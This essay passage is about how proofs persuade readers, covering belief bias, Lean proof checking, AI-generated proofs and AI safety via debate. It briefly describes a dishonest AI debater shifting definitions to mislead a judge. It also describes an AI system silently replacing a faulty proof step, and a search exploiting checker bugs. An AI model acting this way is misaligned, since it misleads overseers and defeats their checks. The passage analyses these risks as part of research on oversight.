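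The surveys measure different things, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. But they all indicate that a published proof has a real chance of containing a mistake and that most mistakes are repairable. A reader who has seen only one proof of a surprising theorem has good reason to be cautious. That reason weakens as other people, or the original author, prove the theorem in different ways, as Cantor did in 1891.

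### Why long proofs can still convince

Mathematicians are often surer of a theorem with a long proof than of many everyday facts. David Hume's worry about fallible reasoning seems to make that confidence unjustified, because if each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a chain of 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020) argue in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that most proofs are networks, not chains. Two separate lines of reasoning may support the same claim, so it survives if one fails. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a single chain of 200 steps has an 18% chance of containing a mistake. The chance that two independent chains of 100 steps both contain one is less than 1%.

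A conclusion can also support the claims it depends on. Proving that 1 + 1 = 2 from a set of axioms makes the axioms more credible, because people already believed the sum. In Viteri and DeDeo's computer model, a simulated reader either believes or disbelieves each claim in a proof. The reader tends to change its belief about a claim to match its beliefs about neighbouring claims, both those the claim depends on and those that depend on it. It starts by giving each claim a 75% chance of being true.

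Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs written for Coq, a proof checker like Lean, and on four texts by people: one by Euclid, one by Apollonius, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Average confidence rose suddenly as the error rate per step fell to around 10%. With an error rate of 1%, belief in the final theorem was above 99% for most of the Coq proofs, including Cantor's theorem that the real numbers are uncountable. It was above 99.9% for Euclid's text, which contains 475 claims, although a single chain of 475 steps would have less than a 1% chance of containing no errors at that rate. Belief was 94% for Wiles's proof and 91% for Spinoza's *Ethics*. Viteri and DeDeo attribute part of Wiles's lower score to the fact that he wrote for experts and didn't cite common lemmas every time he used them.

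In the model, disbelief spreads through the network as easily as belief, which may also explain how a proof can fail to persuade. If the simulated reader relies too heavily on the plausibility of conclusions, doubt about the theorem spreads to the steps, good axioms can no longer counter it, and confidence in a sound proof falls. Hodges suspected something similar of the people who sent him refutations of Cantor.

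Viteri and DeDeo present this as an account of how people come to believe proofs, not of when they should, and they tested it on networks of claims rather than on readers. They also warn that a proof containing an error can lead to many reasonable-looking conclusions and so convince people just as suddenly. Their data include no invalid proofs for comparison. The feeling that everything in a proof fits together is therefore weak evidence that the proof is correct. Kempe's readers presumably had that feeling during the eleven years before the error in his proof was found.

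### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. The standard experiment is by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave students short passages, told them to assume that everything in the passage was true, and asked whether a certain conclusion followed. Stripped of the surrounding prose, one problem was like this:

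- No addictive thing is cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- So some cigarettes are not addictive.

The argument is valid, but few people believe the conclusion. Changing the last line to "So some addictive things are not cigarettes" makes the conclusion obviously true and the argument invalid. It is invalid because, in a world where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things, both premises would hold but every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

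The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the conclusion.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed logically. The bias remained in the third experiment, which repeated the instruction to say yes only if the conclusion followed logically. Logic affected students' answers mainly when the conclusion was hard to believe.

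The students went wrong more often by accepting bad arguments for things they already believed than by rejecting good arguments for things they doubted, although the second error is the usual worry about belief bias. Joseph Bertrand's support for Carton's false proof of the parallel postulate looks like an example of the first error. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, described a habit that looks like another. Bernstein quotes him as saying that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles correct ones "is hardly ever checked in detail".

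Outside the laboratory, an unbelievable conclusion is a fair reason to suspect that something is wrong with an argument. The students' mistake was to object to a step in the reasoning when only a premise was open to objection. If all cigarettes are addictive, one of the premises about cigarettes must be false, but the reasoning is still valid.

Some students thought aloud while judging valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Those who talked only about the conclusion rejected the argument, as their beliefs suggested, 70% of the time. Those who worked from the premises to the conclusion did so 30% of the time. In the third experiment, each student judged two such arguments, and students who accepted one were hardly any more likely to accept the other. Belief bias therefore seems to vary within a person from one argument to the next, rather than being a fixed trait that separates biased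 people from logical ones.

### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold

In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare two main explanations of why people's judgments of an argument depend more on its logic when the conclusion is unbelievable. One is that people check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and accept a believable one as long as the premises don't rule it out. Evans and colleagues had doubted the first explanation because students who disbelieved a conclusion were only slightly more likely to go on to mention the premises.

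Both explanations assume that belief changes how people reason. It might instead change how willing they are to say "valid". Suppose each argument strikes a person as more or less strong, and valid arguments seem stronger on average. The person says "valid" whenever the impression of strength passes a threshold. A believable conclusion may lower that threshold without changing the impression.

If a person's impressions of valid and invalid arguments follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, a low threshold for acceptance could lead them to accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. A higher threshold would reduce those rates to 50% and 16%. The gap grows from 24 points to 34, although the person is equally good at telling valid from invalid arguments in both cases. Evans's third experiment shows a similar pattern, though its gap for unbelievable conclusions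 is larger, at 47 points.

In 2010 the psychologists Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit collected people's confidence ratings along with their answers and concluded that belief bias is entirely a shift in the threshold for accepting an argument. Dries Trippas, Simon Handley and Michael Verde replied in 2013 that belief also affects accuracy, depending on the person's ability, the time available and the difficulty of the argument. The later finding makes it unlikely that a shift in threshold explains the whole effect, but it may still explain a good part of it.

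If a reader's reasoning is intact and only their threshold for accepting a proof has shifted, it can help to show them two arguments for the same conclusion and ask which is better. Because the conclusion is the same, its believability cannot favour either argument. The comparison will not help if the reader never examined the steps.

### Belief bias in language models

Researchers have also found belief bias in language models, which learn from human writing. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that models, like people, judged validity more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi looked for the cause inside the models and found that they represent "valid" and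 "plausible" in similar ways. Artificially strengthening the signal for "plausible" changed the models' judgments of validity, and the bias was stronger in models where the two signals overlapped more. Separating the signals reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

Those experiments used short arguments and models now well behind the best, so they do not show how a current model reviews a research paper. Belief bias could explain the twelve failed reviews of the Manin constant proof, since the conjecture was long-standing, but the reviewers could also have missed the error because it was hard to see. One could distinguish these explanations by planting the same error in proofs of a widely believed statement and a doubtful one, then comparing how often reviewers catch it.

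### Mathematicians as readers

Even professional mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about the validity of a supposed proof in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call it valid. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, which makes sense, because a reader who finds no gap may still have missed one.

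Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on the ordinary ones. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, and they knew that colleagues might not share their judgement. This looks more like a difference in standards than in ability. In the terms used for the historical cases, their objections are closer to rule objections than to step objections.

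The author's name also affects how readers judge an argument. *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments in which both students and researchers sometimes found an argument more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name than when it was anonymous. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that the name matters only if the reader is already unsure about the argument. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, and their opinion of identical arguments changed with whether the supposed author was a colleague or an undergraduate.

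It is reasonable to give some weight to an author's reputation. If experts make fewer mistakes, an expert's proof is more likely to be correct before anyone checks it, and this matters most when the reader's own check is inconclusive. Trust in reputation becomes a bias when readers rely on it instead of checking the proof. Their confidence then depends on the same reputation, so a hundred readers who trust the author provide no more evidence than one.

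### Telling doubt from bias

We can distinguish reasonable doubt from bias fairly well by asking whether the doubter has looked for the faulty step and whether they can say what would change their verdict.

Dedekind gave Cantor a specific number that the first proof about the line and the square had missed, and then accepted the corrected proof. The reviewer of 1834 identified no specific error. He objected only that Lobachevsky's conclusion was odd, and nothing in his review suggests that any argument could have changed his mind. Ostrogradsky falls between the two, since he named an integral that he said was wrong but condemned the book while admitting he had not followed most of it.

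Few people have time to look for errors in every proof they doubt. A reader who is only 4.5% confident in a result after one check can reasonably leave the search to others, if two more independent checks would convince them. When someone objects to a rule, the faulty step is a form of reasoning. Brouwer could say which reasoning he rejected and that a construction would satisfy him.

Doubting a proof is reasonable only if the doubter also looks for faults in proofs of results they welcome. Several of Hodges's correspondents seem to have looked only in proofs they found unwelcome, such as Cantor's. Brouwer, however, applied his standard to his own theorems as well.

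An objection that names a step also gives other people something to test, even when it is mistaken. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined reviews of ten results that OpenAI had announced that August. One review seemed to have caught a real error, but software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF. The typeset source showed the bar, and the objection no longer applied.

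## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave open to dispute

The reviewer who objected to a missing bar was misled by text that software had garbled. A proof checker avoids that kind of misreading because it accepts only a formal language in which every symbol has a defined meaning. According to *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026), N. G. de Bruijn created an early proof checker, Automath, in 1967. Lean is now the most popular among mathematicians. The main reason to use it, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), is Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

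### How a proof checker works

The user begins with a formal statement. In Mathlib, Euclid's theorem about primes is

```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

This means that for every whole number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. Despite its name, the theorem mentions no infinite collection, so it is closer to what Euclid proved than to the usual textbook version.

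Lean follows de Bruijn in treating a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. In line 6 of Euclid's argument, a prime G divides both P and P + 1, and therefore divides 1. Lean's library has a function that takes a proof that G divides P and a proof that G divides P + 1, and returns a proof that G divides 1. If someone replaces the second input with a proof that G divides P + 2, the types do not match and Lean rejects the step.

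A small program called the kernel does this matching, and every proof has to pass it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls it the trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whether a person, a search program or a language model produced it. It also avoids the regress in Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise, because it applies a rule without requiring another premise that says the rule is valid. A person who reasons like the Tortoise could still refuse to believe the output.

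Lean has three standard axioms, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* names in a check of its own Lean files.

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Quot.sound` | treating related objects as equal after grouping them, as with 1/2 and 2/4 |
| `Classical.choice` | picking a member of any collection known not to be empty |

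Lean's axiom `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. Lean's library uses it with two other axioms, `propext` and `Quot.sound`, to derive the law of excluded middle by Diaconescu's argument. In that argument, `propext` helps justify the step that says two sets, U and V, are the same.

One Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so a constructivist can check whether a proof uses choice. The list shows what a particular proof uses, which may be more than the theorem needs. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers whose proof does not use choice in one release of Lean but does in the next, because a lemma in the library had changed. The list also leaves out anything built into Lean's rules. The rules for defining types already supply the whole numbers as a finished collection, so the existence of an infinite set, which a finitist would object to,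 is not listed as an axiom.

### Whether the formal statement says what people mean

If the proof checker's kernel works correctly, it settles objections to the steps of the formal proof. People can still object to the premises or the rules of inference, but everyone can find out exactly which ones the proof uses. Objections about meaning take a new form, because someone has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the theorem people care about.

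Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's last theorem says that no nth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two others if n is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write this in Lean is

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the statement. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove would be worse. If the author had accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, the kernel would accept a proof of a case that Fermat could prove.

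Some theorems need thousands of lines of definitions before anyone can state them. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and a recent formal version needs about 5,600 lines of code for its definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the classification false. That is good evidence, but it falls short of the certainty people associate with a proof checker.

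A Lean file may also prove something other than its paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked, though OpenAI had not said so.

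### A false disproof that passed

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted even though it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and Kumar's proof contained something invalid in that part. Three days after Kumar published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the method to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour.

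The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda examined the part that the kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had a different bug, which the proof also exploited. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura draws a more favourable lesson, that the false proof needed two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. Both points are fair, but independent checkers help less when a person or AI system is searching for a proof that will pass all of them, because the search can find a different bug in each.

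Anyone who rejected this disproof because the conjecture had survived so much testing would have been right. Still, the fault was a specific bug that people could look for, and they found it in days.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one, con-leche, that has been proved to accept only what has an interpretation in set theory. Like Beltrami's disc, this is a proof of relative consistency, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked the proof, which makes the reassurance slightly circular, but it would take very bad luck for a bug in that kernel to let through a false proof of precisely this claim.

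### Proofs too long for their referees

The first famous successes of formal proof were with arguments that people could not finish checking. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which Alfred Kempe mistakenly thought he had proved in 1879. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered a smallest such map. It must contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of neighbouring countries. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map can. A smallest map needing five colours therefore cannot exist.

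The computer calculations took more than a thousand hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that relying on them made the proof partly an experiment, which is a rule objection. The part meant for human readers was also very hard to check. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read it in the 1990s, they gave up and made their own proof, with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof checker Coq verified in full, including the calculations. Readers then had to trust one general-purpose kernel instead of a collection of special programs.

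Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture had a similar history. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by oranges stacked in the usual pyramid. Hales submitted hundreds of pages and a large body of computer code to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which appointed twelve referees. After about four years, their leader reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it. The journal published it anyway in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the proof, which he and more than twenty collaborators finished in 2014.

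Two well-known essays question how much this kind of checking achieves. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, connect it with other results and use it. They were criticizing the formal verification of computer programs. They thought nobody would read such long and tedious proofs, so nobody would have good reason to believe them.

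William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to understand why four colours are enough, and the computer proof did not explain this. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted that unread proofs would not convince people, whereas Thurston expected people to be convinced but dissatisfied.

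### An exponent of 9/4

The results of autumn 2026 tested both predictions, and one result contradicted what many specialists expected. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the count to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any such method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and by 2024 mathematicians had shown it was at most about 2.371.

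Maier (2026) says in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. They had no proof, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions on the question as coming down to "a sense of how the world should be."

On October 2, OpenAI released a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4. This was a great advance, but it was consistent with the expected answer. Rafael Pass soon confirmed it with an independent constructive proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam confirmed it by another route and extended it to every field (any number system with the usual four operations). They also showed that this type of argument could never give a bound below 9/4, but left open whether another type could. By October 27, specialists also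 had a paper on the result, Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

OpenAI's second proof, a 111-page argument released on November 24, showed that the exponent is exactly 9/4, ruling out an exponent of 2. For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is ten times n², and the gap widens as n increases.

1. Suppose some method beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
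2. Then one can use it to compress certain networks, built to test whether all the words in a list are different, and go on compressing them.
3. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks.
4. Enough rounds of compression would take them below the minimum, so no such method exists.

The Lean version states the result in a short, readable file. It defines a calculation as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one step, and states that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. This is not quite the paper's theorem, which also allows division. The difference is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

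Six days after the release, Maier wrote that experts in algebraic complexity would have to judge the new geometric part of the argument. His reservations were about the parts that the Lean file does not cover. He did not defend the old expectation or suggest that the answer's strangeness counted against the proof.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The original Hirsch conjecture was that on a polyhedron in d dimensions with n flat faces, one can get from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, so it exactly meets the limit. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that exceeds the limit by 5%. The remaining question was whether the number of edges needed is at most some polynomial in n and d. The answer matters because the textbook simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation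 problems, moves from corner to corner, so it can't be fast in every case if some of the shortest paths are extremely long.

OpenAI's disproof also appeared on November 24. That week, Huiberts wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* of not having looked at the proof, but added that "they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." This is reasonable by Bayes's rule. If a false proof had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past a checker, a single pass would raise a reader's confidence in the proof from 0.1% to about 99%, whereas the fallible human check considered earlier raised it to only 4.5%. The 1 in 100,000 figure is only illustrative, and the Collatz episode is a reason not to assume that it holds for a proof designed to deceive.

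Gil Kalai accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture within four days, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). He had led an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture, and he was "especially happy" to see it refuted. A colleague was already planning a seminar to study the new work.

This is a weaker test of persuasion than the exponent, because Huiberts reports that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true, others false, and most would not have bet either way. People who write about a result within days are also more likely to be pleased with it than their colleagues are. Huiberts did question how much the result matters. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and practical versions of the simplex method slightly alter the numbers in the problem as well as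 moving from corner to corner. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that such versions are fast.

### Accepted before anyone understood it

The gap between believing a result and understanding it was wider for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and controls how evenly the primes are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, again working with Claude, released a proof on November 20 as Lean code, without a paper. The code runs to 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge explained that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages.

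The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several kernels, including con-leche, had accepted the result.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore wrong to expect that people would have no good reason to believe a proof that nobody reads. They were right that belief depends on a community's work, but the community now scrutinises the statement, the definitions and the checker instead of the proof. These are far shorter than the proof and serve for many proofs at once.

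Torres notes that on the day Alpöge released the code, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis also appeared online, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Only the proof Alpöge released had passed a reliable check. That, rather than belief bias, explains why the two were received differently, since both reached a conclusion that most number theorists already expected.

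Thurston's prediction was more accurate. Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean", as Torres reports. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them, not by certainty, since all three had passed Lean. The first was a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which people can read. The second, about the related Navier–Stokes equations, has a clear general strategy, but its text still needs work. The Riemann proof came last.

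De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, go further and deny that AI has solved such problems. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use, and they hold that a real solution needs both. They were writing about OpenAI's September proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force, and they agree that its Lean version "secures certainty." The dispute is therefore partly about what "solve" means. Their stronger point is that certainty without ideas is of limited use to later mathematicians. They admit that having ideas without certainty is at least as serious a failing. Kempe's proof is an example, since readers understood it but it was wrong.

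Terence Tao had raised a more practical worry on September 3, a few days before OpenAI's announcement. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) argued that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting and that the problem was valuable mainly as a source of new mathematics. He worried that a solution generated mostly by AI might spoil it for that purpose. Thurston recalled that something similar had happened when he proved theorems about foliations so quickly, and with so little explanation of his methods, that other people left the field.

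*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection to OpenAI's proof. It argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so its success does not show that the written argument is correct. An AI system asked to produce a formal proof that passes may replace a faulty step with a sound one without saying so. The paper also proves that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that this task is harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. This general result does not show that any particular translation is wrong, so the paper's examples carry more weight. The objection does not cast doubt on the formal theorem, but it matters to anyone who hopes to learn from OpenAI's written proof why the theorem is true.

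OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement also set off a debate about how much of the credit belonged to people. Scientific American reports that the main step in another result, from OpenAI's model Astra, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, which the company's first press release did not seem to acknowledge. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes the mood after OpenAI's October release as ranging from excitement to frustration.

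### A surprising answer and a disputed rule

Lobachevsky waited decades for readers, while the first expositions of the 9/4 exponent appeared within weeks. Faster communication and better checking explain some of the difference, but readers also had to give up different things to accept each result. Researchers who expected an exponent of 2 had always called it a conjecture. They agreed on what an arithmetic operation is, how to count operations and what would prove them wrong. To accept the proof, they had to abandon a guess about the answer but none of their methods. Many of Lobachevsky's contemporaries treated the parallel postulate as a known truth, so they could treat any conclusion that denied it as evidence against his theory.

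Even Brouwer could have accepted the overall form of the argument for 9/4, which assumes that a faster method exists and derives a contradiction. Constructivists also prove impossibility this way. He might have objected to a use of excluded middle somewhere in the 111 pages. He could have checked the list of axioms to see whether the Lean version used choice, but he would not have found a reason there to accept choice.

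Machine checking would not have settled the older disputes about infinity either. Mathlib contains a proof that the real numbers are uncountable, and every kernel would accept its steps. Kronecker would have objected to the definition of a real number, which the kernels take as given.

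## The argument that checkable steps will persuade a debate judge

A proof checker can test only what someone has written in its formal language, and most questions people ask AI systems have no formal version. Debate is meant for such questions, and it uses a human judge instead of a proof checker. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

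### How a debate works

The debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge is instructed to choose a winner, for example the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and training adjusts both systems to win more often. After training, people can use a system's opening answer without holding the debate.

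Irving and colleagues hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat this as a claim to test by experiment. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater gives the best reply available instead of listing everything in favour of a place, so the judge has to settle only the point where they stop. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves in the board game Go can still count the score at the end.

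A dispute about counting primes shows how a large claim narrows to a leaf claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they reach a leaf claim.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
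|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks a few additions and then decides whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds. If Alice had said 25 and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no wrong figure to pick.

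### What the theorem proves

Suppose the judge is an efficient program, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve some problems alone and can check supplied solutions to others, such as a factor of a large number. Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets such a judge solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

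The proof uses the known fact that any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE can be restated as a question about a game. Alice and Bob take turns making statements, and the question is whether Alice can choose hers so that, whatever Bob replies, an efficient test accepts the result. If the judge applies this test, Alice can force a win exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge also has very little to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and its two inputs. If the calculation has a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits (0s or 1s) to identify a step, and the judge reads three more bits to check it.

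Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and both depend on the judge. In the 2018 theorem, the judge is chosen to suit the problem, so the theorem guarantees only that a suitable judge exists, not that any particular person is one. Later work models human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any question in a single step. The correct answer to a leaf claim is then whatever the oracle answers, and the correct answer to the original question is whatever follows from the leaf claims. Debate therefore reveals the truth only if the oracle's answers are true, which the theorems assume. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) similarly objects that one recent model of debate works only if somebody observes the fact that is supposed to be unobserved.

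### Five premises

To get from these theorems to the claim that an honest AI system will persuade a human judge, one needs five premises.

1. The debaters and the judge agree on what the question asks.
2. A true answer breaks down into leaf claims that the judge can decide.
3. The honest debater can find this breakdown, and can find the flaw in a dishonest one.
4. The judge decides the leaf claims correctly.
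5. The judge accepts the conclusion after granting the leaf claims.

### Agreeing on the question

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists shifting definitions among the ways its argument could fail. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.) If the judge sees only leaf claims, which are not broken down further, a debater could define a term differently in different places and make an invalid argument look valid.

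For example, if "line" means a chord of Beltrami's disc, several lines through a point can miss a given line. If "line" means the path of a light ray, surveyors use lines to measure land. A debater who combined the two claims could seem to prove that surveyors' lines break the parallel postulate.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the same trick in debates between people. A dishonest debater would say something ambiguous early on and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. Their remedy is to save a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit that part. A debater who meant a chord in one place and a light ray in another would probably contradict itself.

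This remedy catches an inconsistent debater, but it doesn't detect when the judge understands the question differently from both debaters. Alice and Bob might both use "line" in Hilbert's sense throughout, while the judge, like Frege, takes the question to be about lines in space. Explaining what they mean might not be enough, since Hilbert explained himself to Frege, who still thought Hilbert had changed the subject.

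### Breaking an answer into parts a judge can decide

People and AI systems know some things that they cannot derive step by step. An experienced researcher may correctly judge that a plan will fail, based on its resemblance to many earlier failures, but have no argument that would convince anyone else. Buhl and colleagues think this could be a particular problem in AI research, where much depends on taste. Even when a full argument exists, it may be too long to produce, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can happen when the AI system's own reasoning is quite short.

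The usual reply is that the judge needs to follow only one path through the argument and need not understand every term on it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob defends the lemma. The dispute narrows to whether the free functor is unique. Both debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the free functor must be unique, so Bob wins. Alice can't move on to a different lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

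The argument holds when the judge accepts the kind of reasoning involved. If the debater uses an unfamiliar method, they must convince the judge that it is sound, which Irving and colleagues concede "might prove to be impossible". Woodhouse could not convince his critic that operations on imaginary numbers were sound, and only later did Hamilton's pairs break them down into statements about real numbers. A true answer may therefore have no breakdown that a judge would accept until somebody invents one.

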